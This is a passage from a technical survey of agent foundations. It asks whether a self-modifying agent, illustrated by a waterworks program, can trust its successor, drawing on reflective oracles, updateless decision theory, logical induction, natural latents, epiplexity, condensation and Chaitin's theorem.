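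A program can narrow down its own probabilities by querying the oracle about one value of $p$ after another. It can get arbitrarily close to the exact value but never confirm it, so the loophole resembles the one in the approximate reflection principle. For programs that never print anything, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs so that the total is still one.

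Wyeth and his coauthors apply the device to an old problem in game theory. Two players each try to learn the other's strategy by Bayes' rule. This works only if each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. But a clever player's strategy depends on its beliefs about its opponent, whose strategy depends on its beliefs about that player, and so on. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. They called this having a "grain of truth", and for two decades most results on it were negative.

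With a reflective oracle, such a class exists. It contains every strategy that an ordinary program could follow, along with the best strategies for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. When players with these beliefs play a known game repeatedly, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only their own strategy. Wyeth and his coauthors prove a similar result for players who don't know the rules in advance and who use a different learning method.

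Unlike AIXI, agents with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain them, because they belong to the class of programs they reason about. The 2025 paper also builds on an earlier variant, Self-AIXI, to construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future behavior. But an agent can model itself without being embedded. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI models itself separately from the environment, and so does not treat itself as part of the world.

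No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on the right ones. In general, nobody can tell how close the answers are at any given time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of the work, compares this to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

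The oracle is too powerful for trust between agents. Demski observes in *seeking collaborators* that it allows a sort of prophecy, in which a program can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. A waterworks program could query the oracle for the probability that its successor opens each valve in each situation, which would be forecasting the successor's behavior rather than Vingean reflection.

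### Estimates that arguments can overturn

People often make good guesses about mathematics by treating things as unrelated until they find a connection. For example, about one in $\ln N$ of the numbers up to $N$ is prime. If whether $x$ is prime were unrelated to whether $x + 2$ is, both would be prime for about one in $(\ln N)^2$ values of $x$, which gives an estimate of the number of such pairs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to make this kind of reasoning precise.

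They define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess, which further arguments can change. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimator must weigh both, whereas a program that checks proofs can stop at the first valid one. The same reasoning about primes predicts as many prime pairs $x$ and $x + 1$ as $x$ and $x + 2$, until somebody points out that one of any two neighboring numbers is even. For $x$ and $x + 2$, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

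Christiano and colleagues also raise the possibility that obstructions like Löb's may not apply to heuristic estimators. An example gives some reason to expect this. Consider the sentence "given this set of arguments, the estimator's output for this sentence is below one half". If the output is 0.5, the sentence is false, but 0.5 was a reasonable estimate for something the estimator could not check. Someone can then run the estimator and submit a record of the result as a new argument. The estimate should fall to zero, but this creates no contradiction because the sentence was about the old set of arguments. The estimator never has to assign certainty to a claim about the output it is currently producing.

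We don't know whether this amounts to self-trust, because nobody has a suitable estimator to examine. Christiano and his coauthors list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, a proof that a quantity is not negative should keep its estimate from being negative, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, so a successor that has considered more arguments than its parent could still be further from the truth about a particular valve.

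### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks results about probability can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious, and he prefers agents that maximize expected value to agents that must prove every action safe. He and his coauthors start from the fact that a conventional expected-value maximizer often has good reason to rewrite itself.

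Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. If it could modify itself before the flip, it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

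*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. For an observation $o$, the agent picks

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\bigr],$$

where $u$ is how good the outcome is and the expectation uses the agent's original beliefs, without updating on $o$. This agent pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself first.

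An agent that uses probability instead of proof can still fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red is the better choice, and it may end up with only $5. Choosing both presses in a single decision would solve this. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behavior. They find the result unsatisfying because such an agent has no later decisions to trust.

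Their main theorem concerns the agent that decides one situation at a time. Suppose the waterworks program could hard-wire today its response to tomorrow's flood alarm. The theorem assumes that doing so is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone in a world where tomorrow's self would give that response anyway. This is worth no more than leaving the code alone and having tomorrow's self give the best response. The program knows that tomorrow's self will follow the same decision rule, and the theorem assumes that the program expects this rule to do as well as the best response. Hard-wiring therefore offers no advantage, even if the program doesn't know what tomorrow's response will be.

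The assumption about the decision rule matters most. The program must rate tomorrow's choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and his coauthors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also severely restrict self-modification, so that each change affects the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further changes. A program that replaces its whole codebase is far outside these limits.

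The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, and logical induction should help with this. But an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so the agent would be committed to opinions it held before it had done any thinking. Demski and his coauthors suggest extra conditions that might make the early beliefs usable and conjecture that a better theorem would follow.

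*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up to their theorem, allows the agent to misjudge its later choice. An error adds at most its own size to the apparent benefit of self-modification, and under further conditions on how the agent learns, the average error goes to zero over time. This improves on assuming that the agent makes no error. However, occasional errors can remain large even as the average goes to zero, and a program that hands over control once needs to be right on that occasion.

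The 2025 theorem treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known with certainty. A newer paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is closer to the situation of a program on a real machine, which could be disrupted if a burst pipe flooded the server room. Demski describes the change as incremental in his January 2026 progress report, *Understanding Trust: Project Update*.

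He now places most of his hope in a theory of concepts. He expects a better understanding of abstraction to let researchers define agency, alignment and similar notions in a way that still holds when an agent changes how it represents the world, and he credits Eisenstat's theory of condensation for most of this optimism. The leading researcher on self-trust is therefore looking to abstraction for help, but he has not yet published a theorem connecting the two subjects.

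The use of probability is not an obstacle to such a theorem. An agent with a reflective oracle can have coherent probabilities about a world that contains the agent itself, and entropy and conditional independence keep their usual meanings there. A logical inductor needs no oracle, but its probabilities are incoherent on any given day, and whether the theorems on natural latents still hold for such probabilities is a separate question. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions do not link a reasoner's later confidence in a sentence to whether the sentence is true, whereas the self-trust theorem does so using only probabilities and expected values.

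## Can the theorems be extended to reasoners with limited computing power?

Suppose a logical inductor is pricing sentences about two machines that print the same digit of pi. On some early day, it prices "the first machine's digit is even" and "the second machine's digit is even" at fifty cents each. It prices each of the four combinations (both even, both odd and the two mixed cases) at twenty-five cents, as it would for two unrelated machines. But a proof that the machines always agree has just appeared, so it prices "the digits are both even or both odd" at a dollar.

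These prices meet the conditions of the theorem on natural latents but contradict its conclusion. Whether the digit is even is a redund, because either printout determines it and the two certainly match. A constant is a mediator, because each combination of even and odd has a probability of 0.25, or 0.5 times 0.5. By the theorem, the constant should determine whether the digit is even, but whether it is even has 1 bit of entropy. The proof requires "both digits are even" to be as probable as "the first digit is even", since the machines agree, but here their prices are 25 cents and 50 cents.

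### Questions that stay out of reach

A trader could buy "both even" and "both odd" for fifty cents in total, sell "both even or both odd" for a dollar, and keep the difference whatever the digits are. A logical inductor can make a pricing mistake like this once, but not forever. Garrabrant and his coauthors consider an endless series of sets of sentences, all the same size, each provably containing exactly one true sentence. If a quick program can write out the series, the prices of the sentences in the $n$th set on day $n$ add up to almost a dollar once $n$ is large.

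This is enough to recover the theorem for a series of questions. Let the $n$th question be about a digit of pi so far out that no trader can calculate it by day $n$. A hundred sentences cover the possible pairs of printouts. Their prices on day $n$ are almost coherent, so a small adjustment turns them into a probability distribution. Small changes to a distribution over a hundred outcomes change its entropies only slightly. The inequality for natural latents therefore holds with an extra error that goes to zero as $n$ grows.

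If the digits look random to every trader, the price of each possible value approaches ten cents. The price of "the machines agree" approaches a dollar, because a single theorem proves that they agree at every position. In the limit, the digit behaves like a natural latent with 3.32 bits of entropy.

The result depends on the questions getting harder as the reasoner improves. The inductor's probability for any statement about one fixed digit eventually approaches one or zero, and the entropy approaches zero with it. The inductor's limiting probabilities form a coherent distribution, but that distribution gives every provable sentence a probability of one, so only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove have any entropy. The question in the waterworks program, however, is a fixed one about one valve on one day.

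### Making a few sentences coherent by hand

An agent that needs an answer now could choose a few sentences and repair their prices itself. There are $2^k$ ways to mark $k$ sentences true or false. The agent can discard the ones it knows to be contradictory and spread its probability over the rest, staying as close to the original prices as it can. The theorems on natural latents need only a joint distribution over finitely many outcomes, so they all apply to the repaired beliefs.

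But there are many ways to make the repair. In the example with even and odd digits, an agent that trusts the price of "both even or both odd" will conclude that the printouts share 1 bit, and that the natural latent is whether the digit is even. An agent that trusts the prices of the four combinations will conclude that the printouts share nothing, and that the only natural latent is a constant. A third agent might minimize the total squared change across all seven prices. It would then give the machines a 75% chance of matching, so the printouts would share about 0.19 bits. All three agents start from the same prices, so whether they find a concept depends on which repair they choose.

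The repair also takes a lot of computation. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations of truth values, and even deciding whether a given set of prices is coherent is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would show that the two classes are equal, but whether they are is still an open question.

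### A translation that exists but is infeasible

Agents with perfectly coherent beliefs can still be unable to translate each other's concepts. Bob was in this position when his latent was the product of Alice's two primes. A variant of that example removes every difference between the two latents except the difficulty of the calculation. Two sensors record the same random string $S$ of $n$ bits, and each adds independent noise:

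$$X_1 = (S, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (S, N_2).$$

Alice's latent is $S$. Bob's is $f(S)$, where $f$ is a *one-way permutation*. This is a rule that matches every $n$-bit string with a different $n$-bit string, and that a computer can apply in polynomial time but cannot reverse in polynomial time, except with a negligible chance of success. Modular exponentiation is a common candidate. It raises a fixed number to the power $S$ and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. (A large quantum computer could reverse it.)

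Both latents are natural because each sensor reading determines $S$ and therefore $f(S)$, and the readings are independent given either one. The latents also have the same uniform distribution, and therefore the same entropy. By the translation theorem, $H(S \mid f(S))$ is zero, but Bob can find $S$ only by inverting $f$.

Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist. A proof would show that P and NP are different, but the converse might not hold, because a one-way permutation has to be hard to reverse for typical inputs and not only for the worst ones. A much stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The new algorithm is faster than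 exponential but does not run in polynomial time, so the example with Alice and Bob still stands. It does rule out some of the strongest one-way functions, because an algorithm can now reverse any function computed by a circuit of size proportional to $n$ in less than exponential time.

### Translating by simulation

Bob might use $f(S)$ as a concept because it lets him recognize a reading that contains $S$, though he cannot use it to predict what either sensor will show. Similarly, a login server that stores a scrambled version of each password can recognize the right password when a user types it, but cannot produce it.

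Wentworth and Lorell give both agents generative models, which describe how latents give rise to observations, but they do not limit how much computation the models may take. Suppose Bob must also be able to efficiently simulate a reading from the first sensor given the value of his latent, and suppose Alice has an efficient rule $f_1$ for reading her latent off that sensor. Bob can then translate his latent into hers by simulating a reading and applying $f_1$ to it. This works because his latent determines hers, so the simulated reading must contain the same value of her latent as the real one. If Alice's latent were $S$ and Bob's were $f(S)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation, this procedure would efficiently invert $f$. That is impossible, so Bob could not simulate the reading efficiently in that case.

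The method also tolerates errors. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the distribution of Bob's simulated readings. The simulator's shortfall is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(X_1 \mid \Lambda_B)}{Q(X_1 \mid \Lambda_B)}\right],$$

which is zero for a perfect simulator. If Alice's latent is exactly $f_1(X_1)$, then

$$\Pr(\text{Bob's answer is right}) \;\ge\; 2^{-\left(H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) + D\right)}.$$

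To see why, let $Q(a \mid \lambda)$ be the chance that Bob's procedure gives the answer $a$ when his latent is $\lambda$. His chance of being right is the average of $Q(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least $2^{-z}$, where $z$ is the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)}$. In turn, $z$ equals $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$ plus the simulator's shortfall in predicting Alice's latent. This shortfall is at most $D$, because a simulator can't be worse at imitating one feature of a reading than the whole reading.

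The original theorem bounds $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$. If this entropy is 0.1 bits and the simulator is perfect, Bob is right at least 93% of the time. If the simulator also has a shortfall of 0.1 bits, he is right at least 87% of the time.

The converse also holds in a similar form. Suppose Alice wants to efficiently translate every mediator that lets Bob simulate both sensors efficiently into her own latent. If Bob can simulate the second sensor's reading from the first, he may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be efficiently readable from $X_1$. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

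This is encouraging in the waterworks example, where the old program defines safe water as a function of twelve test results. Its successor models water in terms of molecules and flows, but it may be able to simulate the twelve results and run the old program's safety check on them, without defining safety in terms of molecules. As with the original theorem, this works only where the two programs' predictions of the test results agree.

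### Measuring what a limited observer can use

One could instead build the limits on computation into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. If $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$, then

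$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

This is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can achieve. The *usable information* that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers the loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, these are the usual conditional entropy and mutual information, but for a limited observer they can differ greatly from those quantities. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it provides almost no usable information to someone who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing a message can never increase its mutual information with anything else.

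A predictor should have to produce samples quickly, as Bob must when he translates by simulation, as well as evaluate probabilities quickly. If fast evaluation were the only requirement, a predictor of $S$ from $f(S)$ could take a proposed string, apply $f$ to it, and assign it probability one if the result matches and zero otherwise. These probabilities are correct, and a computer can calculate any one of them quickly. The usable information would then be the full $n$ bits, and the definition would not capture the difficulty of finding $S$ from $f(S)$.

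Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, require both. They consider programs that can sample from a distribution and evaluate its probabilities within a time limit $T$. For a random variable $X$, let $P^*$ be the program that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The second term, for this best program, is the *time-bounded entropy* of $X$, which measures how unpredictable $X$ remains. The length of the program itself is the *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can find in $X$.

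A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, so an efficient observer sees a million bits of noise with almost no structure. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, so this result relies on the same kind of assumption as the example with Alice and Bob.

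### Which steps of the proof fail

The proof that a mediator approximately determines a redund does not carry over to these new quantities. The proof relies partly on the fact that learning more cannot make an observer's best prediction worse, which still holds under Xu and colleagues' definition as long as the predictors can ignore what they have learned. But the proof also replaces the information that $X_1$ provides about the redund with the information that the redund provides about $X_1$, and then uses the chain rule to split it up. Both steps require information to be the same in either direction.

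For an observer with limited computing power, the total information in two variables can depend on the order in which they are observed. Let $X$ be a uniformly random string of length $n$ and $Y = f(X)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation. In ordinary information theory, $H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$ equals $H(Y) + H(X \mid Y)$, because both are the entropy of the pair. Finzi and colleagues prove that when the observer is limited to polynomial time, the second sum exceeds the first by more than any fixed multiple of $\log n$, once $n$ is large enough. This happens because $Y$ is easy to predict from $X$, but $X$ is hard to predict from $Y$.

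They also show that if an efficient model predicts $f(x)$ well from $x$, and can also predict $x$ from $f(x)$, then its two ways of calculating their joint probability must disagree for at least one $x$, which violates Bayes' rule. An agent that is coherent about every such pair would need to be able to invert the function. Limited computing power therefore results in incoherent beliefs, like those of the logical inductor.

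A theorem may still be possible even though the proof fails. In the example with the two sensors, $f(S)$ is a mediator by the ordinary definition. But an efficient observer who knows only $f(S)$ will predict the first sensor's reading much better after seeing the second one, because the second one contains $S$. If we measure dependence by usable information, $f(S)$ is not a mediator, so the example is no longer a counterexample. The argument about translation by simulation is consistent with this. It replaces the failed steps with ordinary probability theory, applied to the output of a single simulator, and the shortfall $D$ accounts for the weakness of Bob's simulator.

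### A single fact can still be free

These definitions account for the difficulty of factoring and of reversing a permutation, but they give an odd result for the millionth digit of pi, which is 1. Xu and colleagues define the best predictor as the allowed predictor with the lowest loss. One of the simplest predictors always assigns probability one to the digit 1. It needs no calculation and is never wrong about this digit, so the digit has zero entropy for any observer who can use this predictor. Finzi and colleagues also count the length of the program, but a program that always answers 1 is very short.

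The observer might not know that this is the right predictor. Finzi and colleagues make a related objection that usable information limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find it. Their own definition still involves a search over all programs that run within the limit, including those with a lucky answer built in. The waterworks program has the same difficulty with a yes-or-no question about a valve. Either "always say it is safe" or "always say it is unsafe" is a perfect predictor, but the program hasn't worked out which.

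Questions become hard again when a predictor has to answer many of them, because building in all the answers would make it very long. Logical inductors also have useful guarantees for a series of questions, but none for a particular question on a particular day. Both approaches measure a method's performance over many cases, which is easier to define than what a reasoner should believe about one fact.

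### Concepts that depend on the computing budget

Some of Finzi and colleagues' experiments suggest that limited observers need concepts that an unlimited observer would not. The experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps after a given starting state. The starting state determines the later state, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the later state given the starting state is zero for every rule.

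Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the networks quickly learned to predict. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random noise. On Rule 54 they improved slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. This rule produces "gliders", patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so an observer without enough computing power to simulate every step can still make good predictions by learning about gliders.

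In a further experiment with Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final state directly with networks that could work through the intermediate states. With a small computing budget, the direct approach did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose as it presumably learned more about the gliders. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step approach suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the simple underlying rule and could run it.

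This complicates the idea of a concept that any two agents must share. A glider is a useful concept at one computing budget but may be unnecessary at a larger one. The successor to the waterworks program will probably have more computing power, and it may drop some of the old program's concepts that it no longer needs. Translation by simulation could still recover them, since a successor that can run the rule can also produce the patterns that the old program would recognize. But Finzi and colleagues' measure captures only how much structure an observer finds. Two observers could find the same amount without sharing any concepts, so a theorem about shared concepts would need more than this measure.

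### Replacing entropy with description length

A different extension uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of probability distributions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant. The conditional version, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $y$ as input. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

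Mediation and redundancy have natural counterparts here. A string $\lambda'$ is approximately a redund if short programs can produce it from $x_1$ alone and from $x_2$ alone. A string $\lambda$ is approximately a mediator if, for someone who has $\lambda$, describing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together saves almost nothing over describing them separately. Daniel Hammer, Andrei Romashchenko, Alexander Shen and Nikolai Vereshchagin proved in 2000 that every linear inequality between entropies also holds for Kolmogorov complexities, up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length. The central inequality about natural latents is one of these, so

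$$K(\lambda' \mid \lambda) \;\le\; I(x_1 : x_2 \mid \lambda) + K(\lambda' \mid x_1) + K(\lambda' \mid x_2) + O(\log n),$$

where $I(x_1 : x_2 \mid \lambda)$ is the saving from describing the two strings together.

This version applies to mathematics. Suppose the two machines each print the first million digits of pi. A coherent reasoner is certain of both printouts, so their entropy is zero, but their Kolmogorov complexity is positive because a program that calculates pi has some length, perhaps a few thousand bits. The printouts share all of this complexity, and the shared content is a program, which could reasonably count as a mathematical concept.

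But Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. If $N$ is the product of two primes and $p$ is the smaller one, $K(p \mid N)$ is tiny, because a short program can factor $N$ and print the smaller factor. The same is true of $S$ given $f(S)$, because a short program can try every possible string. So Kolmogorov complexity, like conditional entropy, treats a reasoner as knowing the answers even if it could never finish the calculations.

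Finzi and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, counting only programs that finish within a time limit, works badly for pseudorandom strings. A fast program can print a million pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed, so the string has low time-bounded complexity, but an observer without the seed still cannot predict the next bit. The time limit applies to producing the string from its shortest description, not to finding that description. It also breaks the rule that information is the same in both directions, so the proof of the inequality above no longer works.

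### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation asks how to organize information so that it is easy to use. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks find the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions, and the aim is to minimize the total text fetched.

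For example, suppose guests bring questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics to a desk. Both subjects use differential equations, which take 100 pages to explain. Fluid mechanics needs another 60 pages and population dynamics another 40. If each subject has its own complete notebook, a guest who asks about both needs 300 pages. Putting everything in one notebook lowers this to 200, but a guest who asks about only one subject also needs all 200. The best arrangement is to put differential equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. A guest then needs 160 pages for fluid mechanics, 140 for population dynamics or 200 for both, which is the minimum in each case.

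The notebooks correspond to latent variables. In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks' lengths become entropies, and a clerk must fetch at least the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this lower limit for every set of questions. Eisenstat's comparison theorem shows that two approximately perfect condensations of the same questions have latent variables that approximately correspond.

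Perfect condensations do not always exist. Suppose the answers to two questions are independent coin flips, and the answer to a third is whether the two flips match. Any two of these answers are independent, so no notebook can usefully have more than one tag. Each answer then needs its own 1-bit notebook, for a total of 3 bits. But any two answers determine the third, so the three answers together contain only 2 bits of information.

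*Research directions in condensation*, a survey of open problems in the theory, therefore explores weaker conditions that could still lead to agreement. In an *almost perfect* condensation, one can recover each latent from any sufficiently large share of the observations it affects, given the broader latents above it. If the latents of two such condensations also affect clearly different sets of observations, they should match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one condensation should still be determined by a small number of latents in the other. The survey's main example is a collection of dice with hidden biases, where each observation combines rolls of two dice. The survey describes this example as artificial and calls for more realistic ones.

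### Mathematics in the notebooks

In the probabilistic version of condensation, a fact can appear in a latent only if someone is uncertain about it. For example, a latent can contain a coin's bias if the bias is unknown, but if everyone knows it, it is background and takes up no space. Theorems have a probability of one, so they are always background. This version therefore treats mathematics exactly as the theory of natural latents does.

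The algorithmic version uses strings and program lengths instead, as in the story about the information desk. In this version, a notebook can contain differential equations, and it takes up space even though its contents could not have been different. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, a set of notes on this version, describes a main program with access to a list of other strings. The program and strings together must print all the observations. To score a set of observations, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly, then adds up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the ideal arrangement has one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, and one for the background, plus the main program that puts them together.

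The notes also describe a flaw. Suppose the observations are 1,000 random bits, each with a 70% chance of being a 1. Their entropy is about 881 bits, but a string for each bit has to be at least one bit long, so the strings take up at least 1,000 bits. Recording the 70% figure in the main program doesn't shorten them. The notes credit Eisenstat with a proposed remedy, which is to let the main program assign probabilities to the other strings and to measure each string by its improbability instead of its length. Each 1 would then add 0.51 bits and each 0 would add 1.74, for an expected total of about 881 bits. The remedy is sensible, but it brings probability distributions back into a version of the theory that was meant to avoid them.

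A larger problem, which Demski's review emphasizes, is that the clerks can follow any instructions perfectly and the theory completely ignores how much thinking they have to do. A clerk with unlimited patience wouldn't need 100 pages on differential equations, because the clerk could derive whatever a guest asked for from a page or two of axioms and definitions. The ideal library would shrink most of mathematics to that page or two. We find the notebook on differential equations natural because deriving its contents each time would take us too long. The algorithmic version gives mathematics a place in the library, but a theory of which mathematical concepts a real reasoner needs would still have to account for how much the clerks have to compute.

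### Chaitin's theorem

Kolmogorov complexity has one direct connection with proof theory. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any consistent formal theory $T$ that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number $L$ such that $T$ cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than $L$, even though almost all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits.

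The proof uses a program that searches through all the proofs in $T$ until it finds a proof that some string has complexity above $L$, then prints that string. The program contains only the axioms of $T$, some instructions and the number $L$, which takes about $\log_2 L$ bits to write down, so if $L is large enough, the program is shorter than $L$ bits. If the search succeeded, $T$ would have proved that no program that short prints the string. But $T$ can reproduce any finite calculation, so it would also prove that this program prints the string, and $T$ would be inconsistent.

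Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used this result in 2010 to give a new proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. There are more strings of $L + 1$ bits than programs of at most $L$ bits, so at least one of these strings has a complexity above $L$. If there were exactly one, running the short programs would eventually produce all the others, and $T$ could then prove that the remaining string was complex. By Chaitin's theorem a consistent theory cannot do this, so there must be at least two. The same argument shows that there must be at least three, and so on until the count exceeds the number of strings. If $T$ could prove its own consistency, it could prove each step of this argument and derive a contradiction.

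Chaitin's theorem limits what an agent can prove about algorithmic natural latents. Alice can prove that her latent is a redund by presenting short programs that compute it from each observation. Proving that a latent is a mediator is harder, because she must show that the two observations share no hidden pattern. The direct way is to prove that no short program prints both, but the theorem rules out such proofs once the noise is much longer than $L$. She can be almost certain that two long strings of coin flips share no pattern, but only by using probability, which the algorithmic version drops.

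None of this gives the agent a reason to trust a successor. If a successor produced a proof that some string had a complexity above the limit for its theory, the agent would know that the theory was inconsistent. The agent learns very little from the absence of such a proof. It also cannot use complexity to identify the theories whose theorems are true. One could extend Peano arithmetic with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, or with the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two extensions differ by a single negation sign, so they have almost the same description length and almost the same limit $L$. If Peano arithmetic is sound, both extensions are consistent, but only the first is sound.

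## Can a theory of abstraction describe a map that contains itself?

Neither entropy nor description length gives the waterworks program a reason to trust its successor. Wentworth's 2019 essay, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, suggests that finding one may have to wait until researchers extend a theory of ordinary maps to maps that describe themselves.

### Ordinary maps first

A street map of New York has to leave out the positions of most atoms in the streets because they won't fit on a sheet of paper. The only exception Wentworth allows is a territory with so much symmetry that a small map can describe it perfectly. He starts with ordinary maps and asks which questions someone can answer from a street map, given how the cartographer made it. He also asks how "how far is Times Square from the Met?" becomes a measurement on paper, and how a construction crew can combine a street map with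 a map of the water mains to decide where to dig.

Even a small map can contain itself. Wentworth suggests it could represent itself with a pointer, a symbol that stands for the whole map. Diagonalisation is harder to handle because something in the territory reads the map's prediction and then makes it false. Wentworth calls this the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world-models. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also treats self-reference as a major obstacle.

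Wentworth expects a good theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules for self-referential ones. He calls this "level 1" and thinks it has to come before "level 2", where an agent asks what would happen if it changed the process that makes its maps. The waterworks program is at level 2 when it designs a successor.

### A forecast that changes the traffic

Wentworth's example of diagonalisation is an online traffic map. If it sends everyone to the clearest road, that road fills up. He suggests that randomising the recommendations could make the map more accurate, and a small calculation shows how.

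Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning, either by the highway or by the river road. The trip takes $10 + h/50$ minutes on the highway with $h$ cars and $15 + r/50$ minutes on the river road with $r$ cars. If the map predicts that the highway will be faster, every driver takes it, and the trip takes 30 minutes when the empty river road would have taken 15. If the map predicts that the river road will be faster, every driver takes that instead, and the trip takes 35 minutes when the empty highway would have taken 10. Predicting a tie is also wrong if drivers respond by splitting evenly, because 500 cars on each road make the trip 20 minutes by highway and 25 by river road.

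Now suppose the map recommends the highway to each driver independently with probability 62.5%. About 625 drivers take the highway and 375 take the river road, so both trips take about 22.5 minutes. Chance variation in the number of cars typically changes either trip by less than 20 seconds. The map can publish "about 22.5 minutes" as its forecast for both roads and be right. No driver expects to save time by ignoring the recommendation, so everyone following it is a Nash equilibrium.

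The general idea is a fixed point. If the map predicts that a share $p$ of drivers will take the highway, and a share $g(p)$ does so in response, the forecast is accurate when

$$g(p) = p.$$

If $g$ is continuous, at least one such $p$ exists. The problem in the example is that all the drivers switch roads at the same threshold, so $g$ jumps from one to zero. With randomisation, the map can give a share between these two values. In logical induction, the requirement that traders' orders change continuously plays a similar role.

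Randomising works less well against someone who wants the map to be wrong. Wentworth imagines a troll in the transportation department who checks the map and closes roads to make it wrong. If the troll can see which road is marked clear before closing one, the map will always be wrong, however that road was chosen. If the troll has to decide first, marking one of the two roads clear at random, with equal probability, will make the map right half the time.

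### Why a valve is different

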